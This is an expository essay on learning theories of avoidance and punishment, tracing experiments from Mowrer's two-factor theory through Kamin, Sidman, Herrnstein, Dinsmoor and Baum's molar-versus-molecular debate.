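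A dog that jumps a barrier at the buzzer gets two results at once: the buzzer stops and the shock does not come. Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Psy 342 Learning & Memory* gives the prediction of two-factor theory, that animals will learn to avoid only to the extent that their response ends the warning signal. Leon Kamin (1956), in *The effects of termination of the CS and avoidance of the US*, separated the two results. (The CS is the warning signal and the US is the shock.) He trained four groups of rats to cross between two compartments:

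| Did crossing end the warning signal? | Did crossing prevent the shock? | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Most |
| Yes | No | Intermediate |
| No | Yes | Intermediate |
| No | No | Least |

The second group supports Mowrer. These rats crossed more than the rats whose crossing achieved nothing, even though a shock still followed each crossing and might have discouraged it. The third group is a problem for him. Their crossing left the frightening signal on, so their fear should not have fallen straight away, but they learned about as well as the second group. Preventing the shock therefore seems to have been more than a by-product of reducing fear.

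A defender of Mowrer could reply that the signal did eventually end for the third group, so their relief was merely delayed. In a further experiment, published in 1957, Kamin let rats prevent the shock by crossing but delayed the end of the signal by different amounts. Rats with longer delays avoided the shock less often, as Thorndike would have expected if the end of the signal is a reward. The result doesn't show that the third group learned only from late relief.

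### Dogs that went on jumping

Suppose a dog has learned to jump every time it hears the buzzer. It now hears the buzzer repeatedly without a shock, a procedure called fear extinction that normally reduces fear. Dymond (2019), in *Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders*, quotes the complaint that "every trial is an extinction trial once avoidance is fully acquired". As the fear declines, the dog should lose both its motive for jumping and its reward. It should start to miss jumps, perhaps get a shock, and learn again.

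Solomon, Kamin and Lyman Wynne published a very different result in 1953. They trained dogs with intense shocks to jump a barrier at a signal, then disconnected the shock. The dogs were still jumping after 200 trials. Solomon and Wynne also noticed that practised dogs looked much less upset than they had at the start of training.

Krypotos and colleagues treat this as evidence that avoidance can continue after fear has been extinguished, but the dogs did not get an ordinary extinction treatment. A dog that jumps within a second or two turns the buzzer off before the moment when the shock used to come, so it never finds out what would happen if it stayed. Solomon and Wynne thought that the fear did not extinguish because the dog jumped before it had time to become afraid. Krypotos and colleagues mention that the dogs' fear returned when something prevented them from jumping, which suggests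 that the calm dogs still regarded the buzzer as dangerous.

Solomon and Wynne's explanation accounts for why the fear lasts, but it makes it harder to identify what rewards the jumping. If a dog jumps before it becomes afraid, the jump cannot reduce its fear, so nothing reinforces that jump. The explanation therefore works only if the dog is occasionally slow. On a slow trial it would become afraid, jump, feel relief and then jump promptly on later trials for a while. This is possible, but it means that rare moments of relief sustain a long run of unrewarded jumps.

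Solomon's lecture gives another hint that fear still matters. When experimenters punish an avoidance response with the same unpleasant event they used in training, the response usually gets stronger at first. Punishment should ordinarily weaken a response, but if fear drives this one, a new shock makes the animal more afraid and so more likely to respond. Solomon cites an experiment by Carlsmith, who trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn. Rats that he then punished with the event used in their training kept running longer than rats that he punished with the other one.

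### Measuring fear somewhere else

None of this shows how afraid a practised animal is, because the main evidence for its fear is the jumping that the fear is supposed to explain. Kamin, Brimer and Black (1963) measured fear separately. They first taught rats to press a lever for food. Then, in a different box, the rats learned to avoid shock when a warning signal sounded. Some rats trained until they had avoided one shock, others until they had avoided 3, 9 or 27 in a row. Finally, the experimenters returned the rats to the lever and played the warning signal while the rats were pressing for food.

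A frightened rat presses less. Researchers usually express the effect as a suppression ratio:

suppression ratio = D / (D + B)

Here D is the number of presses during the signal and B is the number in an equal period just before it. If a rat presses 20 times before the signal and 20 times during it, the ratio is 20/40, or 0.5, and the signal had no effect. If it presses only 5 times during the signal, the ratio is 5/25, or 0.2. A rat that stops pressing during the signal has a ratio of 0.

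The rats' fear rose early in avoidance training, but rats that had avoided 27 shocks in a row suppressed their pressing less than rats that had avoided 9, so the more practised rats were less afraid of the signal. If a fall in fear is the reward for avoiding a shock, the reward was shrinking while the avoidance it was supposed to maintain stayed strong.

This experiment answers the charge that the two-factor theory is circular, because it uses lever pressing for food to measure fear independently of the avoidance response. The results could have supported the theory, but they went against its simplest version, in which stronger avoidance needs stronger fear. They don't rule out a more cautious version, in which a little relief is enough to maintain a habit that a lot of relief created, since the practised rats may have had some fear left. But anyone who holds this version should specify how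 much relief is enough.

Another reply redefines fear. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, the weak relation between avoidance and overt fear is less of a problem if fear is "a central state or expectancy rather than a peripheral response". A dog could then be afraid, in this sense, with a steady heart and a relaxed posture. This is reasonable, since people also behave cautiously without trembling. But if fear need not appear in the heart rate, the posture or the lever pressing, the explanation is circular again, because the only evidence for the fear is the jumping it is supposed to explain.

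### Signals of safety

A two-factor theorist can look for the reward in something that begins when the animal responds, rather than in the end of the warning signal. The Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski had this idea in the 1930s. A response always produces some feedback, such as a click from the lever, the feel of a jump or the sight of the other side of the box. Shock never follows that feedback closely. Through classical conditioning, the feedback comes to predict safety and suppress fear, which makes it a reinforcer.

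Williams (2001), in *Two-factor theory has strong empirical evidence of validity*, argued that safety signals of this kind remove the theory's main difficulties. In his account, they act as positive conditioned reinforcers and also slow the extinction of fear. An example from Krypotos and colleagues illustrates the second effect. An anxious person will fly only with tranquillisers in their pocket. When the flight passes without a panic attack, the person credits the tablets and goes on thinking that flying is dangerous. In the same way, a dog that has learned that jumping brings safety has little reason to conclude that the buzzer is harmless.

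Safety signals also explain the third group in Kamin's experiment. Crossing did not turn off the warning signal for those rats, but it still gave them feedback that no shock was coming. Consistent with this explanation, Krypotos and colleagues report that animals can learn to avoid even if the warning signal continues, and that they learn faster when the response takes them to a safe place. In a study by Rescorla and LoLordo, dogs jumped a barrier when they heard a tone that had predicted shock but held back when they heard a tone that had predicted its absence.

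*Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* (Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues, 2014) used a safety signal that the experimenters could switch on and off, a sound. A rat had about 15 seconds to press a lever before a series of shocks began. A press cancelled the shocks and started five seconds of guaranteed safety, during which a tone or a hiss played. After training, the rats got two levers that cancelled shocks equally well, but only one produced the sound.

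The seven rats pressed the lever with the sound more than the other one. Their preference switched when the experimenters moved the sound to the other lever, although it was not statistically reliable in that phase, and it switched back when the sound returned to the first lever. In a later session without any shocks, the rats still preferred the lever with the sound (the average square root of presses per minute, the scale used for the statistics, was 1.2 for that lever and 0.6 for the other). The experimenters ran this session only after a clear preference had appeared, so it shows that the preference outlasted the shocks but doesn't show how often such a preference develops.

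When Fernando and colleagues removed the sound altogether, the rats avoided less, even though each press still cancelled the shocks. They also pressed more during the silent five seconds of safety than they had when the sound was playing. Fernando and colleagues took this as a sign that the sound suppressed fear. But presses during those five seconds did nothing, so the sound may simply have signalled that pressing was useless. The difference was reliable only when the average time before the shocks was 15 or 117 seconds, not 57. Fernando and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested afterwards that two opposite influences had cancelled out at 57 seconds. That explanation needs its own test.

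They then changed the value of the sound without changing what the lever did. Some rats heard it after a morphine injection, away from the lever. Others got morphine and the sound in separate sessions. Later, with no drug and no shocks, the rats that had heard the sound while on morphine pressed the lever more to produce it. Pairing the sound with amphetamine had no such effect. Morphine and similar drugs increase animals' facial reactions to pleasant tastes, so Fernando and colleagues suspected that relief and pleasure share some of the same brain circuits.

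The reassuring sound seems to have strengthened the rat's habit of pressing each time it occurred, without the rat pursuing it as a goal. In a further experiment, pressing produced no sound for the first ten minutes of the test, and the rats with the morphine history pressed no more than the others. They pressed more only once the sound began to follow their presses again. If they had been pressing in order to hear the sound, they should have pressed more from the beginning, because the sound was now worth more to them.

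### A reinforcer that works only when the animal is afraid

Meehl wanted a reinforcer from one situation to work in another, and the evidence that safety signals do this is mixed. In an earlier experiment that Fernando and colleagues describe, rats learned that a sound meant no shock, but they did not learn a new response to produce the sound. Other rats did learn a new response to produce a sound that had accompanied sugar pellets.

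Fernando and colleagues explain the failure with a theory in which two motivational systems, one for attractive things and one for unpleasant things, suppress each other. When a rat is frightened, the unpleasant system is active and suppresses the attractive one. A safety signal quiets the unpleasant system, so the attractive system rebounds, and this rebound reinforces whatever the rat has just done. In a calm rat, the attractive system is not suppressed, so it cannot rebound. The rats had to learn the new response in a place where they had no particular reason to be afraid.

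This is more than an excuse, since food is also a poor reward for a rat that has just eaten. It also predicts that rats should learn the new response with the same sound if they are trained somewhere that frightens them. To test this fairly, an experimenter would have to measure the fear beforehand, with something like Kamin's suppressed lever pressing, rather than infer it from whether the sound works.

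The theory is strongest when the safety signal is a tone, which an experimenter can observe, remove, assign to a different lever or pair with a drug. It is much harder to test when the signal is the feel of the animal's own muscles, since every response produces some such feeling. This matters for experiments in which rats learn to avoid shocks without any warning signal or added sound, because the theory then needs unobservable causes for both the fear and the relief. Baron and Perone (2001), in *Explaining avoidance*, credit two-factor theory with leading researchers to look for the stimuli that connect a response with its distant effects. That is an advantage if researchers sometimes report finding no such stimuli.

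### Perhaps avoidance needs no reward

Rats in Fernando and colleagues' laboratory seem to have cared about the shock as well as the tone. In earlier work, the laboratory had given rats free shocks under morphine, which presumably made the shocks less unpleasant. When these rats later returned to the lever without the drug, they avoided less. This test included no shocks, so their behaviour seems to have depended on how bad they now expected a shock to be. They behaved as if they were trying to prevent the shock, whereas Mowrer had called its absence a by-product.

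Martin Seligman and James Johnston had proposed such an explanation in 1973. As Krypotos and colleagues describe it, the animal prefers no shock to shock. It expects a shock if it does not respond and no shock if it does, so it responds. Solomon's dogs kept jumping because no shock followed each jump, as they expected. They never stayed long enough to learn that staying no longer led to a shock. An animal can learn this when a barrier forces it to stay, and blocking the response does tend to reduce later avoidance. The theory still includes conditioned fear, but the fear does not have to maintain the jumping.

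The expectation is no more observable than relief, so Seligman and Johnston's theory does not explain avoidance by observable causes alone. They also did not say how expectation and fear affect each other. Peter Lovibond later proposed that the expectation of harm produces the fear. In his theory, safety signals reduce avoidance while they are present but do not reinforce it, which conflicts directly with the rats' choice of the lever with the sound.

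Robert Bolles offered another explanation that did not need a reward. He argued that a frightened animal already has a small set of defences, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, and only has to learn when to be afraid. Rats learn very quickly to run from a shock but slowly to avoid it by rearing up on their hind legs. If only a fall in fear mattered, the two should be about equally easy to learn. According to the Oxford University Press chapter, ending the warning signal is unimportant when the response is a natural defence, and feedback matters more for other responses. So relief may explain very little of what a rat learns in Solomon's alley but a good deal of what it learns at a lever.

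Krypotos and colleagues found something similar in people. Participants saw one shape that was always followed by a shock and another that never was. The experimenters then detached the electrodes and asked participants to move towards or away from the shapes on a screen as quickly as they could. Participants were faster at avoiding the dangerous shape and approaching the safe one than the reverse. Their movements did not remove the shapes or prevent anything, so they could not have learned this from the consequences. Faster reactions are a much weaker form of avoidance than refusing to fly for years, but the result shows that an inclination to avoid can begin without a reward.

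### What people feel when the shock does not come

People, unlike dogs, can rate their own fear and relief. Therapists have long applied Mowrer's theory in exposure therapy, in which a patient faces a feared situation until the fear declines. They discouraged patients from leaving early because the relief might reinforce avoidance. But Krypotos and colleagues report that patients improved about equally whether they ended the exposure while their fear was high or after it had fallen. If relief from fear were a powerful reinforcer in these circumstances, the patients who left early should have done worse.

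Dymond describes an experiment by Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) in which participants learned to avoid a shock. The experimenters then withheld the shocks and made avoidance impossible. When avoidance became possible again, participants resumed it and reported more fear. In two-factor theory, fear causes avoidance, but here the chance to avoid seems to have revived the fear, perhaps because participants took the return of a safety measure as a sign that they needed it.

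Vervliet's group also asked people how pleasant their relief was when an expected shock did not arrive. The participants noticed their relief and rated it highly at first, but the ratings declined as the missing shocks became familiar. This decline resembles the pattern in Kamin's rats, and relief that fades with practice explains how avoidance starts better than why it continues. Some theorists attribute the decline to a shrinking difference between what a person predicts and what happens.

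A rating of relief cannot show that the relief caused the next avoidance response, so researchers also need to vary the supposed reward. Fisher and Urcelay (2024) did this in five experiments, reported in *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*. Participants could prevent an unpleasant event by pressing the space bar at the right time, and a safety signal then appeared on the screen. Later, with the unpleasant event switched off, they saw two new warning signals of uncertain meaning. Pressing during one of them produced the familiar safety signal. In two experiments, pressing during the other produced nothing. In two more, it produced a figure that differed from the safety signal in colour, or in both colour and shape.

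The unfamiliar shapes are an important control because rats or people might respond merely to produce a sound or picture, whatever it signals. The two levers in Fernando and colleagues' experiment did not exclude this. Fisher and Urcelay concluded that safety signals reinforce avoidance in people, but the familiar signal may have worked because it showed participants that they had pressed at the right time, rather than because it made them feel better. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking participants to rate their relief after each signal and checking whether the ratings predict who presses again.

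## Can avoidance and punishment be explained by observable events alone?

In 1953 the American psychologist Murray Sidman published an avoidance procedure with no warning buzzer. A rat gets a brief shock at fixed intervals, and each lever press resets the timer. In Staddon's example, shocks come every 20 seconds if the rat does nothing, and each press sets the next shock for 10 seconds later. A rat that presses at least once every 10 seconds never gets a shock. A single press just after a shock brings the next one forward, from 20 seconds after the last shock to a little over 10, so the rat has to keep pressing. Most animals that respond at all on this procedure respond often enough to receive few shocks.

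Two-factor theory explains avoidance by a warning signal that frightens the rat and a response that ends the signal. In Sidman's experiment, an observer can see or hear no signal before the shock, and pressing the lever changes nothing else in the box. So either the theory is wrong or the rat has a warning signal that the experimenter did not supply.

### A warning signal made of time

In 1963 Douglas Anger proposed a version of Mowrer's theory in which elapsed time replaced the buzzer as the warning signal. If each press postpones the next shock to 20 seconds later, a shock never comes two seconds after a press but always comes after 20 seconds without one. A rat that can roughly tell these times apart should come to fear the end of the interval. Pressing restarts the interval, which reduces the rat's fear, and that reduction reinforces the press.

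Other theorists explained avoidance by the sensations of the rat's own movements. When a rat isn't pressing the lever, it is doing something else, such as grooming or sniffing, and it sometimes gets shocked while doing it. The sensations of these activities then become frightening. Pressing the lever replaces them with sensations that shocks rarely follow.

Neither proposal is far-fetched. Staddon notes that when food or shock comes at regular intervals with no other signal, animals learn very well when to expect it, so elapsed time can certainly act as a signal. But time is always passing and an animal is always doing something, so if either can serve as the warning signal, an experimenter can never build a procedure that lacks one. Mowrer's original theory could be refuted, because an experimenter could remove the buzzer and see whether rats still learned. Critics thought that two-factor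 theorists had protected the theory from refutation by proposing warning signals that no experimenter could remove.

Anger's version is more open to challenge than this suggests. It requires time since the last press or shock to predict the next shock, and an experimenter can schedule shocks so that it doesn't.

### Shocks at random

Herrnstein and Hineline (1966), in *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction*, delivered shocks at random. Benedict (1973), in *Response-shock delay as the controlling mechanism in avoidance behavior*, gives the probabilities. After each shock, the chance of another was 0.3 in every two seconds. The rat's first press cut this to 0.1 until the next shock, after which the chance returned to 0.3. Further presses before that shock had no effect.

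The average wait for a shock was therefore 6.7 seconds without a press (nine shocks a minute) and 20 seconds with one (three a minute). A rat that pressed at random about six times a minute would get roughly five shocks a minute. No rat could avoid every shock, and pressing did not guarantee safety, because one press in ten would be followed by a shock within about two seconds. A rat that did nothing still had about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of getting through ten seconds without a shock, compared with 59 per cent after a press.

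Herrnstein and Hineline obtained 15 learning curves from 16 rats. No curve was typical, because some rats began to press more almost at once and others only after a long delay, and the increase was sudden in some and gradual in others. The rats pressed faster when a press reduced the shock rate by more. The experimenters then made pressing ineffective while the shocks continued. Rats whose presses had made only a small difference took longest to stop, making up to 20,000 responses. This makes sense if a rat has to find out that pressing has stopped working, since the change is hard to detect when pressing never helped much. It is harder to explain if a strong reward produces a persistent habit.

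Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that a lower shock rate is enough to maintain avoidance, without an external warning signal or an internal one based on the passage of time. In a 1969 review, Herrnstein extended this into a general theory of avoidance. In this one-factor theory, a reduction in shocks, which an experimenter can count, reinforces a lever press as food does, and fear and relief are not needed to explain it. A buzzer, if there is one, signals when a jump will work, and the dog need not be trying to escape from the buzzer itself.

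Benedict found two weaknesses in the experiment. The first press after a shock lowered the rate of shocks, but it also lengthened the average wait for the next one, and either could have been the reward. The shocks might also have provoked the presses directly. Other researchers had reported that animals respond to a shock even when responding has no effect, and a rat that lunged at the lever after every shock would have made the press that lowered the shock rate. Since the shocks never stopped, provoked presses could account for part of those 20,000 responses, but they don't easily explain why rats pressed faster when pressing was more useful.

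### Fewer shocks or later shocks?

In 1962, Sidman tried to show that rats care about the number of shocks. He gave them two levers, each with its own series of shocks, for instance one every 20 seconds on one lever and one every 40 seconds on the other. The rats settled on one lever, usually the one that removed more shocks. But pressing that lever also gave them a longer average wait before the next shock, as pressing did in Herrnstein and Hineline's experiment.

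To separate the effect of delaying the next shock from the effect of reducing the total number of shocks, an experimenter has to let a response do one without the other. Benedict describes experiments of this kind by Bolles and Popp, by Hineline working alone, and by Lambert and colleagues. Behaviorist Book Club's *Negative reinforcement with shock-frequency increase* summarises another, which Gardner and a colleague published in 1976.

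| Experiment | Effect of a response on the next shock | Effect on the number of shocks | Did the rats go on responding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolles and Popp | None; it could delay only later shocks | Could reduce it | They never learned |
| Hineline, first experiment | Delayed it by 10 seconds | None | Yes |
| Hineline, second experiment | Delayed it slightly | Increased it | At first, then they stopped |
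| Lambert and colleagues | Produced one shock at once | Prevented a series of five | Yes |
| Gardner and colleague | Delayed it by a few seconds | Increased it | Yes |

The rats in three of these experiments behaved as if the delay mattered and the total number of shocks did not. Hineline's second experiment looks like an exception, because the rats stopped pressing. In that procedure a lever came into the box, and a rat that ignored it got a shock after eight seconds. If the rat pressed, the shock came eight seconds after the press, and the next cycle began early. A rat that pressed two seconds into the cycle therefore delayed the shock from the eighth second to the tenth, but got a shock every 12 seconds instead of every 20. Hineline thought that the rats stopped because they were getting more shocks, while Benedict suspected that the delay was simply too short to matter.

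The behaviour of Lambert's rats is harder to explain by delay, because pressing produced an immediate shock. Benedict replied that one shock is less unpleasant than five, so the benefit of postponing the five could outweigh the unpleasantness of the one. This is reasonable, but it implies that the amount of shock matters as well as its timing.

Benedict's own experiment kept the number of shocks constant. Every 31 seconds a lever came into the box and a hissing noise began. A rat that did not press got a shock in the tenth second, and a rat that pressed got the same shock later. For some rats the shock came 19 seconds after the press, however quickly they pressed. For a second group a quick press produced the longest delay, and for a third group a slow one did. The rats learned to press quickly when that delayed the shock longest, and to wait when a slow press delayed it longest. Anger's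 theory predicts only late presses, because the rat's fear should be highest, and its relief greatest, just before the shock is due.

A further group could end the noise and make the lever withdraw, but the shock arrived on time regardless. These rats pressed mainly after the shock. The noise had come before every shock they received, so turning it off should have brought them relief, but it didn't keep them pressing beforehand. (Benedict used only rats that had responded on more than half of the cycles in training, so the results describe animals that had already learned to avoid fairly well.)

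An experimenter can time a delay as easily as count shocks, so this is still an explanation by observable events. But a 19-second delay is complete only 19 seconds after the rat presses, which is too late for Thorndike's law of effect. The explanation therefore also needs something an observer doesn't see in the box, either a trace of the press that lasts until the shock or a signal at the time of the press that the shock is far off.

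### Why does a punished act decline?

Punishment seems simpler than avoidance. If a rat has been pressing a lever for food and an experimenter starts to shock it for each press, it presses less. Thorndike's original law, that discomfort weakens a connection, covered this case. But by 1932 he had concluded that reward strengthened a connection, while punishing it "weakened it little or not at all" (quoted in Church, 1963).

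If punishment does not weaken an act directly, something else has to explain why the act declines. Dunham (1971), in *Punishment: Method and Theory*, found the same assumption in all the explanations then current, that a punished act declines because another act takes its place. Estes and Skinner thought that the animal becomes afraid where it has been shocked and that its fearful reactions get in the way of pressing. Miller and John Dollard thought that it learns to do whatever it was doing when the shock stopped. The two-factor theory, in versions by Mowrer and by the psychologist James Dinsmoor, runs as follows:

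1. The rat reaches for the lever, feels its own movement, and gets a shock.
2. After some repetitions, the feel of reaching for the lever frightens the rat.
3. The rat starts to reach, becomes afraid, and turns away.
4. Turning away ends the frightening sensation, and the fear falls.
5. The fall in fear reinforces turning away, which gradually replaces pressing.

(Dinsmoor left out the fear and said only that the sensation becomes unpleasant.) In this theory, punishment is a kind of avoidance in which the beginning of the punished act serves as the warning signal. This is attractive because one theory then covers both. But an observer can at least see a dog jump a barrier. When a rat is punished for pressing, the warning signal is a sensation, the reinforcer is relief, and the reinforced response is whatever the rat does when it isn't pressing.

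Richard Schuster and Howard Rachlin objected in 1968 that both the reinforcer and the response were "unobserved and unobservable", and they asked how anyone could disprove such a theory. An observer can't see the reinforcer, relief, even if the rat feels it and its learning depends on it. But a camera could record the response, turning away from a lever, though nobody had done so. Researchers had usually inferred the replacement act from the absence of the punished one. This is the circularity that worried Meehl's contemporaries, since a rat that stops pressing is necessarily doing something else.

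### Punished pecks and free shocks

Schuster and Rachlin (1968), in *Indifference between punishment and free shock*, trained pigeons to peck two keys for food. Only one key was available at a time, and both delivered food on the same kind of unpredictable schedule. On one key, every peck brought a shock. On the other, shocks came regardless of what the pigeon did. The pigeons pecked less on the key where pecks brought shocks, but the free shocks did not suppress their pecking.

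This counts against the idea that shocks suppress behaviour only by frightening the animal, because a frightened pigeon should stop pecking in both conditions. The idea might still hold if the punished condition was more frightening, but the pigeons were indifferent between punishment and free shock, so they did not seem to find one much worse than the other. They pecked less where pecking caused the shocks, as Thorndike's abandoned law predicts, and Schuster and Rachlin presented the result as evidence for that law.

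Two-factor theory can easily explain the experiment's result. The feel of pecking predicts a shock on one key but not on the other, so it should become unpleasant only on the first. The experiment therefore rules out a simpler theory of fear, but it doesn't show whether punishment weakens pecking directly or strengthens some unseen alternative. Schuster and Rachlin complained that no experiment would show this.

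### What the animal does instead

Dunham tried to make the alternative acts visible. He wanted to record everything an animal did, so he chose the gerbil, which spends most of its time on a few easily measured activities. He imagined a chamber with food pellets, a drinking tube and a roll of adding-machine paper, which gerbils like to shred, coming through a slot in the wall. In his example, the animal spends 60 per cent of a half-hour session shredding (18 minutes), 30 per cent eating (nine minutes) and 10 per cent drinking (three minutes). The experimenter waits until these proportions are stable and then punishes one activity.

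If the experimenter shocks the gerbil whenever it starts to eat, and it stops eating, it has nine minutes left for other activities. It might shred for longer, drink for longer, sit still, or bite the bars of the floor, as gerbils do when shocked. Some activity has to increase because the session still lasts half an hour, so an increase is not evidence that relief has reinforced anything. Dunham similarly objected that defenders of the two-factor theory could count an increase in any alternative act as support, so measuring the acts would not by itself make the theory falsifiable.

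His method does allow more specific questions. According to the theories, the alternative act *causes* the decline in the punished one. That claim becomes doubtful if no particular act increases, or if a theory predicts the wrong one. The theories of Estes and Skinner and of Miller and Dollard both predict an increase in floor-biting, because it follows the shock more often than any other activity. Two-factor theory allows more alternatives, since anything that interrupts the approach to the food should bring relief.

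Dunham also noticed that punishing one act creates an avoidance procedure for all the others. When eating brings a shock, the animal can avoid shocks by shredding instead. Sidman's procedure likewise punishes everything except pressing, because the shocks that pressing would prevent come while the animal is doing something else. Even shocks delivered regardless of what the animal does can favour some activities. Morse, Mead and Kelleher gave monkeys shocks at fixed intervals and let them bite a rubber tube. At first the monkeys bit it after each shock, but with long training they bit more and more, until biting filled the time between shocks. Biting had no effect on the shocks, but a bite just after one was reliably followed by a long time without another.

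Dunham concluded from his first results that the traditional assumptions were doubtful. As an alternative to theories of relief, he tried to predict the effects of shock from which acts it tends to follow and which acts predict its absence, both of which can be measured. A defender of relief theories could reply that an act that predicts the absence of shock is a safety signal, and that Dunham had accurately described the conditions in which an animal feels relief.

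### Feedback from the animal's own movements

Dinsmoor (2001) made a reply of this kind thirty years later in *Stimuli inevitably generated by behavior that avoids electric shock are inherently reinforcing*. He argued that avoidance is reinforced by the end of a stimulus that goes with shock and by the start of a stimulus that goes with its absence. The experimenter may supply such stimuli, but the animal's behaviour always produces some as well, such as the feeling of its paw going down when a rat presses a lever.

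This theory is better than the one Schuster and Rachlin attacked. It doesn't mention a feeling of relief, and the reinforcer is a sensation that the press produces at once, so it meets Thorndike's requirement of closeness in time. The sensation has physical causes in the muscles and skin, and an experimenter can work out whether it goes with shock or with its absence. In Herrnstein and Hineline's procedure, a shock was a third as likely just after an effective press as just before it. Staddon describes classical conditioning experiments in which the effect of a stimulus depended on this sort of difference between the probability of shock with the stimulus and without it. Randomising the shocks removed the time cue that Anger's theory relied on, but the feel of the lever was still a modest safety signal.

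An experimenter can also add feedback, as Fernando and colleagues did with the sound that their rats preferred, but the natural feedback from pressing a lever is much harder to control. Stiffening the lever or replacing it with a chain would change the sensation, but removing the sensation would require cutting the nerves that carry it. Dinsmoor calls these stimuli inevitable in his title. Because they are, his theory applies to every avoidance experiment and is difficult to test.

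The *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* published several commentaries alongside Dinsmoor's article. Branch (2001), in *Are Responses in Avoidance Procedures “Safety” Signals?*, thought Dinsmoor's position was more parsimonious because it relied on established principles, while its rival had to add a separate process, the reduction of shock frequency. Hineline (2001), in *Beyond the molar-molecular distinction*, complained that two-factor theory does little to explain some important and long-standing results in avoidance. Baum (2001), in *Molar versus Molecular as a Paradigm Clash*, made the most severe criticism, that Dinsmoor's changes had made the theory irrefutable.

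Baum had a point, because Dinsmoor's theory will usually predict avoidance wherever Herrnstein's does. Whenever a response reduces the number of shocks, the feel of making it will be associated with fewer shocks. Testing the theory therefore takes an unusual procedure, such as Lambert's, in which rats that pressed the lever felt a shock next. If only the next second or two matters, the feel of pressing signalled shock and the rats should have stopped, but they kept pressing. Dinsmoor could correctly say that the feel of pressing was still associated with less shock over the following minute, but then he would be using the same quantity as Herrnstein and could no longer claim that the important events happen close to the press. Defenders of Dinsmoor's theory should fix the length of time beforehand so that the theory can be refuted.

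Dinsmoor (2001) was not persuaded by the commentaries. In his reply, *Still No Evidence for Temporally Extended Shock-Frequency Reduction as a Reinforcer*, he observed that his critics had reached no consensus and that their criticisms hardly overlapped. This doesn't show that any of them was wrong. A better objection, suggested by his title, is that a shock rate is an odd thing to call an event.

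### Can a rat observe a shock rate?

At any given instant, a rat is either getting a shock or not. It cannot be getting three shocks a minute at that instant. A rate exists only over a stretch of time, and someone has to choose the stretch and do the counting. For the experimenter this is easy. Staddon gives a formula for Sidman's procedure when an animal presses at random and every press or shock sets the next shock T seconds away:

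R = x·e^(−xT) / (1 − e^(−xT))

Here x is the rate of pressing and R is the rate of shocks. With T at 20 seconds, a rat that never presses gets three shocks a minute. At three presses a minute it gets about 1.7 shocks a minute, at six presses about 0.9, and at 15 presses about 0.1. A researcher can plot this curve and check it against the counts from a long session.

In Herrnstein and Hineline's procedure, a rat experiences individual shocks, not their average rate. Ten seconds could pass without a shock whether or not the rat had pressed the lever, so it could learn very little from a single interval. To respond to the difference between three shocks a minute and nine, it would need to retain something from many intervals, perhaps a running average in which older shocks gradually count for less. We need not assume that the rat notices this average, but the average must affect whatever process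 changes the rat's behaviour.

MacCorquodale and Meehl's distinction applies to "shock rate" as much as to "fear". The term could summarise the experimenter's counts, which are observable, but a summary of a session cannot affect what the rat does during that session. An estimate inside the rat could affect its behaviour, but would be as hidden as relief. Herrnstein's theory has fewer hidden parts than Mowrer's and its input is better measured, but it still relies on something unobservable.

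A defender of the shock-rate theory can also avoid refutation by choosing the period over which the rate is measured. Gardner's rats kept pressing although this brought them more shocks in total, which seems to refute the theory. But a press delayed the next shock, so the rate was lower for a few seconds, and someone who measured it over those seconds could count the rats as support. The earlier objection to Dinsmoor applies here as well.

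Researchers have looked for long-run control by letting a response shorten the whole session. Such a response can reduce the total number of shocks without changing what happens in the next few minutes, so an animal that learns it would seem to be sensitive to the total. Galuska (2000), in *Limits of Sensitivity to Delayed Timeout from Avoidance*, instead described the early end of a session as a delayed rest from avoidance. The response then has one consequence, at a particular time, and theorists do not have to refer to the total.

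Animals may not use rates at all. Staddon describes a pigeon that pecks for food on an unpredictable schedule. If an experimenter starts to deliver half of the food regardless of the pecks, the pigeon usually slows down, even though it gets about as much food as before. It could have compared how often food comes with and without a peck, or it could have used the time between a peck and the next food, which is shorter and less variable when the peck produces the food. Pigeons can detect very small differences of this kind. Staddon says that nobody fully knows which information they use, and the same doubt applies to a rat that appears to be counting shocks.

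### A disagreement that experiments may not settle

Baum would reject the demand for something that acts on the rat at the moment it presses. He distinguishes a molecular view, which explains behaviour by separate responses and stimuli that occur close together in time, from a molar view, which explains it by activities and relations that extend over time. Dinsmoor's theory is molecular and Herrnstein's is molar. *Rethinking Reinforcement* (Baum, 2012) argues that the two views are different paradigms, a term Baum takes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, rather than competing theories. They differ on what behaviour is made of. An experiment can refute a particular theory in either paradigm, but the paradigm's supporters can always invent another. Baum therefore thinks no experiment can decide between the paradigms, and that scientists have to judge which gives the more plausible and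 elegant explanations.

Baum prefers the molar view because molecular theorists have to fill the gaps in time with things nobody has observed. In one of his examples, pigeons got food every 12 seconds whatever they did. Early in each interval they approached a window and flapped their wings, but they stopped before the food came, so the food could not have reinforced these activities by following them closely. The psychologist Peter Killeen proposed that each delivery of food creates arousal, which produces the activities until it fades. Baum calls arousal a hypothetical construct and says he can do without it. In his account, food in a given place induces certain activities, meaning it makes them more frequent there, without any fixed delay between the food and the activity.

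He treats shocks in the same way. Animals evolved to respond to events that affect their survival, and an electric shock induces running and aggression. An abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club applies the idea to Sidman's procedure. It treats the shock as a substitute for injury and proposes that such threats induce activities that lessen or avoid them. If this is right, the rat presses because pressing has become one of the activities that shocks induce, and it needs no reward for pressing, whether relief or a lower shock rate.

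"Induces" needs the same scrutiny as "reinforces". If the only evidence that shocks induce lever pressing is that rats press levers when they get shocks, then saying "induce" only renames the result. Baum has some independent evidence, since shocks provoke biting and running even in animals that can gain nothing by it. But unlike biting, pressing a lever is not a natural reaction to injury, so Baum still has to explain how shocks come to induce it. He answers that activities become linked to an important event when they are correlated with it. A correlation, like a rate, extends over time, so one can still ask how the animal keeps track of it.

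Experiments may not settle the whole dispute, but they have ruled out a good deal within each paradigm. Experiments with random shocks made it very hard to maintain that rats avoid shock only by using an internal clock. Bolles and Popp's rats never learned to press the lever, which counts against the idea that any reduction in the number of shocks is enough for learning. The remaining disagreement is partly about the scale at which to analyse avoidance. Hineline thought that psychologists did not have to choose, and recommended using several scales at once, as other natural sciences do. Physicists can do this with a gas because the behaviour of its particles explains why its pressure and volume are related. No one has yet identified what would explain the relation between a rat's behaviour and its shock rate in the same way.

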